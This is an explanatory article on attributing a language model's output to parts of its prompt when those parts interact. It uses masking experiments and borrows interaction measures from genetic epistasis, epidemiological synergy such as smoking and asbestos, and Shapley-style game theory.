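# Attributing a language model's output when parts of the prompt interact: methods from genetics, epidemiology and game theory

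## Prompt features, masking and what additivity predicts

Prompt attribution means working out which parts of a prompt led a language model to a particular output. A prompt contains an instruction and a question, and perhaps worked examples or retrieved documents. Attribution can help trace a wrong answer to the sentence that caused it, or find planted instructions. The standard method is to remove part of the prompt, run the model again and see what changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a contributive attribution, because it identifies the text that caused a statement. A corroborative attribution identifies text that supports the statement. The two can differ, for example when a model misreads a source and makes a claim that the prompt caused but does not support.

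Removing a part of the prompt shows its effect clearly as long as the parts act independently, but often they do not. The model may need both of two documents to answer a question, or the documents may repeat the same fact, so that either one is enough. The effect of one part then depends on which other parts are present, and the separate effects no longer add up to the total.

### Cutting up the prompt and masking the pieces

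A prompt feature is any part of the prompt that an experimenter treats as a unit, either present or absent. It can be a token (a word or word fragment that the model handles as one symbol), a word, a sentence or a whole document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts with large units and divides only a few selected sentences into phrases or words, which keeps the number of runs manageable. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses words rather than tokens, because models split the same word differently. For example, Llama-2-7B breaks "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole.

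How we divide a prompt into features determines which effects we can find. Qin and colleagues use the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. If we treat the phrase as one feature, it has a single effect, but if we treat it as two, its meaning depends on the combination because neither word means "beginner" alone.

Masking a feature means deleting it or replacing it with a neutral placeholder, then running the model again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use deletion, and they show how it can change the meaning of the remaining text. In their example, the prompt states that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John, so it also changes the meaning of the last sentence. A placeholder at least marks where the removed text was. Qin and colleagues argue that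 a dedicated mask symbol removes a word's meaning without giving the model unnatural input. That seems optimistic, since a sentence containing a mask symbol is hardly ordinary text.

### One number for each version of the prompt

To compare runs, the experimenter needs a single number for each masked prompt. The value function, written v, assigns this number. So v(A, B) is the number when the prompt keeps features A and B, and v(∅) is the number when it keeps neither. The prompt for v(∅) usually still contains the question itself.

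If the answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the model's probability p for that token is a sufficient measure of the output. Many teams convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about −2.2 at 0.1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this because a model that adds up effects can predict any value, and log-odds can take any value, whereas probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same conversion for the same reason.

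Longer answers take one more step. The experimenter runs the model on the full prompt, keeps the answer, and then measures how probable that same answer is under each masked prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the log-probabilities of its tokens:

v = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the masked prompt, ℓ is the length of the original answer in tokens, and yₜ is the answer's t-th token. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, then v = (log 0.5 + log 0.2)/2, or about −1.15. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses a closely related score for each prompt token. It divides the probability of the response with the token in the prompt by the probability without it, then takes the log.

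For commercial models that return text but no probabilities, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model write a new answer and measure how similar it is to the original. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, suggest running each prompt several times with different random seeds and counting the correct answers.

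### Additivity and the interaction contrast

An invented example shows what is at stake. A prompt can contain two features, A and B, and the value function is the probability of one particular answer:

- with neither feature, 0.02
- with A alone, 0.10
- with B alone, 0.05
- with both, 0.223

Together the features raise the probability by 0.203, but the share due to each depends on whether we remove it from the full prompt or add it to the bare one. Removing A from the full prompt lowers the probability from 0.223 to 0.05, a loss of 0.173, or 85% of the total gain. Removing B instead lowers it to 0.10, a loss of 0.123, or 61%. These two shares sum to 146%. Adding A alone to the bare prompt raises the probability by 0.08, or 39% of the total gain, and adding B alone raises it by 0.03, or 15%. These sum to 54%.

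Nobody has made a mistake in measurement here. The shares would sum to 100% both ways if the features were additive, meaning that the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects:

v(A, B) − v(∅) = [v(A) − v(∅)] + [v(B) − v(∅)]

Additivity predicts 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.13 for the full prompt, and the model gives 0.223. The difference is the interaction contrast:

v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = 0.223 − 0.10 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.093

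The same number comes out as a difference between two effects of A. With B present, A adds 0.173; with B absent, it adds 0.08; and 0.173 − 0.08 = 0.093. The contrast is 46% of the total gain, and this accounts for both of the odd sums. Removal charges the joint part to A and then again to B, giving 146%. Addition to the bare prompt charges it to neither, giving 54%. (The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, takes the average of the two answers when there are only two features.)

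Features show synergy when their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, and redundancy when it falls short of that sum. Both terms need a stated scale, because the difference between the joint effect and the sum can change size or sign, or vanish, when probabilities are converted to log-odds.

The contrast is also harder to estimate than any of the four probabilities in it, because it combines the sampling error of all four. Suppose the model in the example returns only text, so the experimenter estimates each probability by running the prompt 100 times and counting how often the output appears. The standard error of the contrast is then about 0.057, so a true value of 0.093 would be only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. Running each prompt 1,000 times would reduce the standard error to about 0.018.

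### When both are necessary, and when either is enough

The example lies between two extreme cases. In the AND case, neither feature affects the answer without the other. In the OR case, either feature alone has the same effect as both together. All three cases in the table have the same starting and final probabilities.

| | Invented example | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
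| A alone | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.223 |
| B alone | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.223 |
| Both | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Share of gain lost on removing A; B | 85%; 61% | 100%; 100% | 0%; 0% |
| Share gained on adding A; B to the bare prompt | 39%; 15% | 0%; 0% | 100%; 100% |
| Interaction contrast | 0.093 | 0.203 | −0.203 |

In the AND case, where the effect requires both features, removing either one eliminates it, so each feature looks responsible for the whole effect. An experimenter who removes one feature at a time in the OR case will see no change and conclude that neither matters, because either feature is enough to produce the effect, although the answer depends entirely on the pair.

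The OR case is common in practice because long reports often repeat a fact, such as a figure that appears in a chart and again in a sentence some pages later. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how this repetition affects masking. The team took questions about such documents, made sure that a copy of the relevant fact was in the input, and masked the location that annotators had marked as the source. Across four models, 76 to 94% of the answers that were correct before masking stayed correct. When the team masked every known copy as well, only 20 to 53% did. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 answers per model, and some answers survived the second test because the figure was still visible in a logo or a picture, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Yuan and colleagues point out that masking one location tests only whether that location is necessary,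 so testing whether the answer depends on the fact requires masking every location where it appears.

Both cases can occur in a single prompt. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the web pages behind an AI-written search answer, is based on the observation that retrieved sources supply both complementary and overlapping information.

Interactions in ordinary language can give words' separate scores the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film-review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress," with the log-odds that the review is positive as the value function. Masking "never" turns the sentence into a complaint, and the score goes from positive to negative. Methods that score word by word therefore give "never" and "fails" each a positive score. A reader who saw only those scores would take "fails" for a word of praise, because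 single-word scores cannot show that the positive effect comes from the pair.

Word-by-word scores can mislead someone who is trying to fix a model. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no dilemma. The model answered correctly only 8% of the time. Word-by-word scores attributed the errors to "trolley", but changing it to "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX, the team's method for finding interactions, identified a group of four words: both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms almost eliminated the errors.

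### Three features

With three features the question becomes whether the contrast between A and B itself depends on C. Take the contrast with C present, subtract the contrast with C absent, and the result is the three-way contrast:

v(A, B, C) − v(A, B) − v(A, C) − v(B, C) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅)

The signs alternate with the number of features kept, and this holds for groups of any size. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives the general definition of an interaction. A group of features interacts if the output cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of the group.

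Kang and colleagues report a case in which the answer to a question lies in three sentences out of 128, and their method identified those three as the strongest three-way interaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer has probability 0.90 when the prompt keeps all three sentences and 0.05 otherwise. With the third sentence masked, the contrast between the first two is 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05 = 0. With the third present, it is 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.85. The three-way contrast is the difference, 0.85 − 0 = 0.85, which is the entire effect. An experimenter who tested the sentences in pairs, with the third one masked, would have found no effect.

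A three-way contrast is hard to interpret by itself. If any one of the three sentences were enough, giving a probability of 0.05 with none and 0.90 with one or more, the three-way contrast would again be 0.85. The pairwise contrasts, measured with the third sentence masked, distinguish the two cases because they are 0 in the first and −0.85 in the second. Qin and colleagues handle this by fitting separate AND and OR terms. In a review that calls the service "terrible" and the food "awful", a single OR term covers both words.

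### How far additivity goes

Many prompts are close to additive. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about the weather in Antarctica with 98 sentences of context, two of which account for nearly all of the context's effect on the response. Removing both lowers the log-odds of the response by about the sum of the losses from removing each alone. An additive model fitted to 32 random maskings predicts the effects of other maskings well. They expect the additive model to fail when many sentences carry the same information, which is the OR case. In their tests, it also predicted less well when the features were single words, possibly because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

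Lauziere and colleagues went further and ran every combination. Before the question "3+2=", they placed at most one of seven instructions and any subset of ten worked sums, five right and five wrong, which makes 8,192 prompts. The value function was the probability of "5" relative to its probability with the question alone. A purely additive fit explained 72% of the variance for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. Because the experiment covered all the combinations and read the probabilities directly, the remaining quarter or so is interaction on this scale rather than sampling noise. Much of it came from the wrong sums. Each one lowered the probability of "5", but most of the pairs of wrong sums that the team's selection procedure kept had a positive interaction (11 of 14 in Mistral-7B, 7 of 9 in GPT-OSS-20B), so two together lowered it less than their separate effects would predict. This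 is a toy problem tested on two fairly small models, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

Tsang and colleagues trace the idea of running all the combinations to field trials that began in 1843 at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and population genetics, argued that these factorial experiments were the only way to learn about interactions, at a time when many researchers preferred to vary one factor at a time. Removing one prompt feature at a time follows the approach those researchers preferred. Geneticists have studied the joint effects of gene variants for about a century, and epidemiologists have done the same for exposures such as smoking and asbestos. Both fields have long argued over which baseline and scale to use when measuring an effect, and these choices change what one would say about A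 and B.

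## Epistasis in genetics: effects measured from one reference or averaged over many

Epistasis occurs when the effect of one genetic variant depends on which other variants are present. Geneticists measure it with the same interaction contrast that applies to prompts, with mutations in place of prompt features. They also have to choose whether to measure an effect against a single version of a gene or average it over many versions. This choice can make the same data appear to contain many interactions or almost none.

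### Three meanings of epistasis

In 1909 the geneticist William Bateson described how a variant of one gene can hide the effect of another gene. For example, a mouse that cannot make pigment is white, whichever coat-colour variant it carries. Geneticists call this masking, which differs from masking in the sense of removing part of a prompt. Similarly, an instruction to answer with a single letter hides the effect of an instruction to write formally.

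Nine years later Ronald Fisher used a similar word, "epistacy", for a departure from additivity in a population. Faure, Lehner and colleagues (2024) explain in *An extension of the Walsh-Hadamard transform to calculate and model epistasis* that this approach measures a variant against the average genetic background of the population, so common combinations count for more than rare ones. The result can change when a variant spreads or dies out, even if the genes work as before.

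The third meaning comes from laboratory experiments, in which researchers make mutations singly and together, then compare the double mutant with what the single mutants led them to expect. That expectation depends on the scale they choose. The most extreme result is synthetic lethality, where a cell survives the loss of either gene but not of both. This is the same as the OR case, with genes in place of sentences. *Genetic interaction networks* (Boucher and Jenna, 2013) reports that 73% of genes appear not to be essential, and explains that other genes, pathways and processes compensate for their loss.

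Heather Cordell, a statistical geneticist, warned in a 2002 review that these meanings do not imply one another. A statistical interaction in a population need not reflect any physical interaction between gene products, and finding none does not show that the genes work separately. In 2008 the evolutionary biologist Patrick Phillips proposed separate names: functional epistasis for molecules acting on one another, compositional epistasis for one variant blocking another's effect on a fixed background, and statistical epistasis for Fisher's population average. Boucher and Jenna confuse these meanings when they describe Fisher's definition as a comparison between a double mutant and its single mutants, which leaves out the population.

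Masking experiments on prompts resemble the laboratory work because the experimenter chooses which combinations to run. But if the experimenter averages over random masks, the result also depends on how often each feature appears, as Fisher's did.

### Two sets of coefficients

A reference-based coefficient measures an effect or interaction from one fixed starting point. Geneticists usually choose the wild type, the form of the gene found in nature. For prompts the starting point can be the empty prompt. The coefficient for a set of features S is

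g(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of features in S, and every feature outside S stays absent. For one feature this is v(A) − v(∅). For two it is the interaction contrast, and for three the three-way contrast. (Game theorists call the same quantity a Möbius coefficient.)

A background-averaged coefficient uses every combination of all n features, including those outside S:

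f(S) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^m v(T), summed over all 2ⁿ sets T

where m is the number of members of S that are missing from T. This calculation is the Walsh-Hadamard transform. For two features it amounts to a table of signs. To get a coefficient, add or subtract the four outputs as its row indicates, then divide by 4.

| Coefficient | v(∅) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A, B) | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
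| Mean, f(∅) | + | + | + | + | 0.098 |
| f(A) | − | + | − | + | 0.063 |
| f(B) | − | − | + | + | 0.038 |
| f(A, B) | + | − | − | + | 0.023 |

The last column uses the earlier probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.223. Feature A adds 0.173 when B is present and 0.08 when B is absent, so its average effect is 0.1265. f(A) is half of that because the transform codes each feature as +1 when present and −1 when absent, so adding a feature changes its code by 2. For the same reason, f(A, B) is a quarter of the interaction contrast of 0.093.

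Adding a third feature, C, doubles the number of rows and columns in the table. The four coefficients that leave C out use the original pattern of signs twice, once for the four prompts without C and once for the four with it. The four coefficients that include C use the same signs, but with every sign reversed for the prompts without C. The divisor is now 8 instead of 4. Each further feature doubles the table and the divisor in the same way.

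The scaling of coefficients differs between papers, so published values are awkward to compare. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, multiply by 2 for each feature in the set, so their coefficient for A is the average effect and their coefficient for the pair is the average interaction contrast. They also show that the reference-based and background-averaged coefficients are versions of the same transform with different weights. They compare the first to a Taylor expansion, which describes a function near one point, and the second to a Fourier expansion, which describes the function as a whole.

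### The AND case in both systems

*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024) gives the simplest case in which the two systems seem to conflict. Two mutations have no effect separately but together raise the measured value from 0 to 1.

The output is 1 when both mutations are present and 0 otherwise. Measured from the wild type, the baseline and the coefficient of each mutation are 0, and the coefficient of the pair is 1, so the effect is pure interaction. In the sign table, the last column, which belongs to the double mutant, contains only plus signs, so all four coefficients are 1/4. Each mutation now has an effect of its own, as large as the coefficient for the pair.

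Neither description is wrong, and both reproduce all four measurements exactly:

v = z₁z₂ = ¼(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) = ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂

Here z is 1 if a mutation is present and 0 if it is absent, and x is the same information coded as +1 and −1. The single effects appear because the first mutation adds 1 on half of the backgrounds and nothing on the other half, which averages to 0.5. f(A) is therefore not the effect of A alone, which is zero.

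The reference-based description also depends on which version we choose as the reference. If we start from the double mutant, reversing either mutation loses the whole effect, so each reversal has a coefficient of −1. The pair has a coefficient of +1 because reversing both loses no more than reversing one. An OR shows the opposite pattern, with three nonzero coefficients from the empty prompt (1, 1 and −1) but only one from the full prompt, because removing either feature alone changes nothing.

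### How much averaging can hide

Measurements on a real protein show how much the two systems can differ. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each mutation here swaps one amino acid for another. In *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019) took two fluorescent proteins, one red and one blue, that differ by 13 mutations. They built all 8,192 combinations of these mutations and measured how brightly each one glowed.

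In one version of the protein, the mutation Y197R lowered brightness by 0.57. When a second mutation, F143S, was already present, Y197R raised brightness by 0.49. The interaction contrast is the difference between these effects, 1.06. When a third mutation, V45A, was also present, the contrast between the first two was only −0.01. The three-way contrast is the change from 1.06 to −0.01, or −1.07, which is nearly twice the size of Y197R's effect on its own. Averaged over all the backgrounds, the three-way term for the same mutations is only −0.29.

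Yet the averaged coefficients summarised the data much better. The 260 that were statistically significant, about 3% of the total, reproduced the brightness of all the variants with an R² of 0.98 (R² is the share of variance that a model accounts for). The 48 most useful coefficients gave 0.94. The mean, single effects and pairs together gave only 0.87, despite being nearly twice as many, so some of the higher-order terms matter. When the team measured effects from the blue protein instead, only 31 coefficients were significant, and they had no predictive value, with an R² of −0.04.

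Reference-based coefficients describe some functions more briefly. An AND of ten features, for example, needs one reference-based coefficient but 1,024 background-averaged ones. Which system gives the shorter description depends on the function and, for reference-based coefficients, on the reference chosen.

### Are proteins simple?

These choices led to a dispute in 2024 over how complicated proteins are. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalysed 20 datasets on antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and others. They fitted models with single effects only, then added pairs, then triples, and tested each model on variants left out of the fit. Their coefficients, which they call reference-free, were averages over all variants. They also included a curve in the fit to account for the limits of what each experiment could measure.

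Single effects alone gave a median R² of 0.91. Adding pairs raised it to 0.96, with no dataset below 0.92, and triples typically added about 0.02. Coefficients calculated by subtraction from the wild type, using single, double or even triple mutants, predicted variants with more mutations with a median R² below 0.2. Park and colleagues concluded that proteins are simple and that earlier reports of widespread high-order epistasis came largely from measuring against one reference and from neglecting the limits of measurement. *The genetic architecture of protein stability* (Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues, 2024) also called the architecture of at least some proteins "remarkably simple".

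Dupic and colleagues, who had produced some of the 20 datasets, objected to an early version of the paper. They agreed that plain subtraction is a poor method, because it computes each coefficient from a handful of noisy measurements, but said that most of the original studies had not used it. Those studies had fitted reference-based coefficients by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared prediction errors over all variants. Fitted this way, the two systems give identical predictions. Because x = 2z − 1, any sum of single effects in one coding can be rewritten as a sum of single effects in the other, and the same holds when pairs and triples are included. The set of possible models is therefore the same in both codings, and so is the best fit.

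They argued that the disagreement was therefore about how to interpret one fitted model. They also rejected the inference that a small share of variance means a small role. In a simulation with 12 sites, they gave the three-way terms the same total size as the pairwise terms and the single effects, yet adding the three-way terms improved the fit only slightly. In one of their antibody datasets, some five-way coefficients reached 0.5, with an estimated error of about 0.005.

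In the published version of their paper, Park and colleagues respond with the example of the two-mutation AND. Measured from the wild type, the true single effects are both 0 and explain none of the variance. A least-squares fit of a model with only single effects assigns 0.5 to each mutation, sets the baseline at −0.25 and explains 67% of the variance. Adding the interaction to the model returns the single effects to 0, while the background-averaged coefficients are 1/4 in both models. Park and colleagues conclude that fitting a truncated model by least squares estimates the averaged description, even when the experimenter labels the results as effects on the wild type. In the preprint, they wrote that most studies used methods that overestimate epistasis, but they softened this in the published abstract to say that many may have done so.

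In a separate response, *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) point out that least squares gives the same answer as subtraction when the model includes terms of every order, so its estimates contain the same noise. In a simulation whose true five-way terms were all 0, the estimated five-way terms were larger than any others. They say this explains how high-order terms can seem large and widespread while accounting for almost no variance, a combination they call self-contradictory.

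That last criticism is too strong, because a large high-order coefficient can explain a small share of the variance even without noise. For an AND of five features, the only nonzero reference-based coefficient is the five-way term, which is 1, as large as the whole effect. If all 32 combinations of features have equal weight, the averaged five-way term accounts for 1/31 of the variance, or about 3%. Park and colleagues still make a good case that people should not mix reference-based sizes with averaged shares of variance without saying so, and that noise can produce the same pattern.

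Their broader claim still holds, at least as a statement about averages. In the five-way AND, single effects and pairs account for 15/31 of the variance, or 48%. In the protein datasets, they accounted for a median of 96%, and still 87% without the curve for measurement limits, so high-order ANDs cannot make up most of the variation in those proteins. The claim doesn't cover what happens near a particular sequence, which matters to Dupic and colleagues because a protein evolves through specific intermediates, and a mutation that is harmless on average may be fatal at the step where it occurs. Park and colleagues accept that reference-based coefficients suit questions about mutations near one chosen sequence, provided the experimenter calculates them directly and pays attention to noise.

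One of their disagreements mostly disappears for prompts. Park and colleagues stress that their coefficients differ from Fourier coefficients when each site can hold any of 20 amino acids, but they grant that with two states per site, one set can be converted into the other by changing sign and scale. A prompt feature has only two states, present or absent, so this conversion applies.

### Why shares of variance mislead

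The 67% in the AND example deserves a closer look, because reports on prompt attribution often quote the share of variance that an additive model explains. Suppose an experimenter keeps each of two features with probability p, independently, and the output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The variance of the output has two parts:

- single effects: 2p³(1 − p)
- interaction: p²(1 − p)²

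The single effects' share of the total is 2p/(1 + p), which is 2/3 at a keep rate of one half and 1.8/1.9, or about 95%, at a keep rate of 90%. A function that is purely an interaction therefore looks almost additive when the masks remove only a tenth of the features. B is nearly always present, so A nearly always has its effect, and the few masks in which it has none contribute little variance.

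The effect is stronger with three features. When each feature is kept 90% of the time, single effects account for 90% of the variance in a pure three-way AND, pairwise interactions for 10% and the three-way term for 0.4%. The same shares apply to the earlier example of an answer that needs three sentences, because rescaling the outputs to 0.05 and 0.90 doesn't change them.

An OR shows the reverse pattern from an AND, because its output is absent only when all its inputs are absent. The table gives the share of variance due to the interaction.

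| Keep rate | AND | OR | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 5% | 8% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 5% | 82% | 2% |

In the invented example, the interaction contrast is 46% of the total gain from adding both features but accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance at these keep rates. Light masking, with 90% of features kept, makes repeated facts (ORs) easy to detect and facts that work only in combination (ANDs) hard to detect. Heavy masking does the reverse, so the choice of mask depends on which kind of interaction the experimenter is looking for.

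William Hill, Michael Goddard and Peter Visscher made a similar argument about genes in 2008, in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*. A variant's frequency in the population corresponds to the keep rate. Many variants are either rare or nearly universal, and at such frequencies even genes that interact strongly can produce mostly additive variance. We therefore can't infer much about how the genes work from a high additive share.

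The AND shows why this holds even though its interaction share is 82% when each mutation has a frequency of 10%. Both are then present in only 1% of cases, so the output hardly varies. Suppose each mutation is equally likely to have a frequency of 10% or 90%. Averaged over the four combinations, single effects make up 90% of the variance, because most of the variance arises where at least one mutation is common.

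The same caution applies to the arithmetic prompts of Lauziere and colleagues, where an additive fit explained 72% and 76% of the variance in two models. Each worked sum was present in half of the prompts. If the ten sums had formed five separate pairs, and each pair had an effect only when both its sums were present, an additive fit would still have explained 67% of the variance in their effects. We therefore can't conclude from the measured figures that the parts of those prompts acted nearly independently.

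The shares credited to single parts and to interactions also depend on what we measure. Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, studied a protein that switches genes on by binding to DNA. They analysed all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four sites, each tested on two DNA sequences. Single amino acids were the main influence on how well the protein bound to DNA in general, but pairs explained most of its preference for one sequence over the other. Three-way terms made up only 2% of the total variance. A prompt experiment could easily find one split for the probability of an answer and another for the model's preference between two answers.

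### Deleting, adding and averaging in prompts

Deleting a feature from the full prompt shows whether the output depends on it, given everything else the user wrote. This helps explain why a particular answer went wrong. Adding the feature to an empty prompt shows whether it is enough by itself to produce the output, which is useful for testing a planted instruction. Random masks give the feature's average effect over many incomplete prompts, most of which no user would send.

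The keep rate connects the three. With two features, the average effect of A is

p × (effect of A with B present) + (1 − p) × (effect of A with B absent)

In the invented example, the average effect of A is 0.089 at a keep rate of 10%, 0.127 at 50% and 0.164 at 90%. It approaches 0.173, the loss from deleting A from the full prompt, as p approaches 1, and 0.08, the gain from adding A to the bare prompt, as p approaches 0. With more features, the average interactions also move towards those measured around the full prompt as p rises, and towards those measured from the empty prompt as p falls. An experimenter who wants to explain one actual prompt, but needs the statistical benefits of random masks, can therefore raise the keep rate. Each feature is then absent less often, so it takes more runs to measure its effect.

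Suppose the random error is equally large in every run, and the experimenter runs all 1,024 combinations of ten features once each. The average contrast for a pair then has one sixteenth the error of a contrast from four single runs. Running those four prompts 256 times each would give the same precision, but it would measure only one pair on one background, whereas the full set of combinations measures all 45 pairs. This is Fisher's argument for factorial experiments, and it holds only if the experimenter wants to know the average.

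An average effect also depends on which features the experimenter varies. Dupic and colleagues object to the name "reference-free" because fixing one mutation or adding another site changes the coefficients. In the AND case at a keep rate of one half, A has an average effect of 0.5. If the experimenter treats B as part of the question and never masks it, A's average effect becomes 1 and the interaction disappears from the results, although the model and the full prompt have not changed.

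## Synergy in epidemiology and what it says about mechanism

Epidemiologists who study people exposed to two hazards at once usually measure effects against a fixed reference, the people exposed to neither. Their measures of synergy are rescaled versions of the interaction contrast. They have also worked out when such a measure proves that some individuals respond only if both causes are present.

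### Measures of excess risk

A risk ratio divides the risk under some exposure by the risk without any. If we treat the probabilities in the invented example as risks, the ratios are 0.10/0.02 = 5 for A alone, 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 for B alone and 0.223/0.02 = 11.15 for both. The relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI, is

RERI = RR(A, B) − RR(A) − RR(B) + 1 = 11.15 − 5 − 2.5 + 1 = 4.65

This equals the interaction contrast divided by the baseline risk, 0.093/0.02. Epidemiologists need the version with ratios because many of their studies can't measure risks. In a case-control study, the investigators recruit a group of patients and a group of people without the disease, so they themselves decide what fraction of the participants is ill. Such a study still gives odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios when the disease is rare. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*,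 describe three related measures:

- The attributable proportion, RERI/RR(A, B), is the share of the risk under both exposures that is due to interaction. In the example it is 4.65/11.15, or 42%.
- A variant, RERI/(RR(A, B) − 1), leaves out the baseline and gives the share of the joint effect. Here it is 4.65/10.15, or 46%.
- Rothman's synergy index, named after the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, divides the joint excess by the sum of the separate excesses: (11.15 − 1)/[(5 − 1) + (2.5 − 1)] = 1.85. A value above 1 means synergy.

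The excess risk of 10.15 therefore splits into 4 for A alone, 1.5 for B alone and 4.65 for the interaction. These are 39%, 15% and 46% of the total, the same shares as on the probability scale.

For prompts, the share of the joint effect is the most useful of these numbers. The original attributable proportion reaches 100% only if the baseline is zero. Even in the AND case, where the whole effect requires both features, it is only 0.203/0.223, or 91%. RERI depends heavily on the baseline, which can be tiny for a specific answer. If the baseline were 0.001 instead of 0.02, and every effect in the example stayed the same size, RERI would rise from 4.65 to 93. The synergy index fails when features lower the probability of the answer. Suppose that probability is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.05 with A, 0.08 with B and 0.06 with both. The interaction contrast is positive, at 0.03, but the index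 is (−0.04)/(−0.07) = 0.57, which looks like antagonism. VanderWeele and Knol advise against reporting the index when its denominator is negative, as it is here.

### Smoking and asbestos

The standard real example is lung cancer. VanderWeele and Knol use these risks, which Hilt and colleagues published in 1986:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% |

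The risk ratios are 6.09 for asbestos alone, 8.64 for smoking alone and 40.91 for both, so the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) is 27.18. Asbestos alone accounts for 13% of the excess risk, smoking alone for 19% and the interaction for 68%. If the two risks were additive, there would be about 15 cases among 1,000 smokers exposed to asbestos, but there were 45.

The interaction was just as prominent in a 1979 study of American insulation workers. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a review, divides their relative risk of 53 into 1 for the baseline, 10 for smoking, 4 for asbestos and 38 for the interaction. The direction of the interaction is fairly consistent across studies, but pooled estimates of its size are much lower. Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues (2015), in *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, combined ten case-control studies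 and got odds ratios of 1.70 for asbestos, 5.65 for smoking and 8.70 for both. The synergy index is 1.44, and the interaction makes up 31% of the excess. In seven cohort studies the index was only 1.11, with a confidence interval starting at 1.00. Part of the gap may arise because several of the case-control studies counted light smokers as non-smokers, in one case people who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, which raises the risk in the reference group and shrinks every ratio.

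### Interaction and effect modification

Epidemiologists often use "interaction" and "effect modification" interchangeably, as Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) do in *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*. Those who separate the terms use "interaction" for the joint effect of two interventions, and "effect modification" for a difference in one intervention's effect between groups, where group membership is not itself an intervention.

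VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with a trial in which investigators randomly assign housing to homeless people and count their later hospital stays. Suppose the housing helps people with jobs more than people without. A city could use that result to decide whom to house first. But finding someone a job might not make the housing any more effective, because jobs were not assigned at random and employment may only be a sign of better mental health.

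A masking experiment that removes and restores both features measures interaction. Other prompt studies measure effect modification, though researchers don't always say so. Suppose a team adds "Answer briefly" to a thousand stored prompts and finds that accuracy falls more when the user has attached a document. This may be because people attach documents to harder questions, in which case deleting the documents would not change the instruction's effect. To find out, the team has to mask the documents too. Comparisons between topics or languages have the same weakness.

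### Sufficient causes

In 1976, Rothman proposed a model of mechanism based on sufficient causes. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together make the outcome inevitable, and it is minimal if every condition in it is needed. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* repeats Rothman's example that drinking contaminated water causes cholera only if other factors are also present. Textbooks draw each sufficient cause as a pie with its conditions as slices. A disease can have many sufficient causes, and two factors are synergistic in Rothman's sense if they are slices of the same pie.

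Outcomes alone often don't determine which pies exist. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, give an example with three factors. A person falls ill whenever exactly one of B and C is present, and also when A, B and C are all present. Either a pie containing A and B or a pie containing A and C would explain the last case, and both explanations predict the same outcomes under all eight combinations of the factors. Even with two factors, there are nine possible classes of pie and only four risks to estimate them from, according to *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*.

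If a person falls ill with both A and B but not with either alone, every account of that person's outcomes must put A and B in the same pie. VanderWeele and Richardson call this a sufficient cause interaction. When both are present, some pie must be complete. If that pie did not include A, it would still be complete without A, and the person would fall ill with B alone. So the pie includes A, and by the same reasoning it includes B. VanderWeele and Richardson extend this argument to any number of causes.

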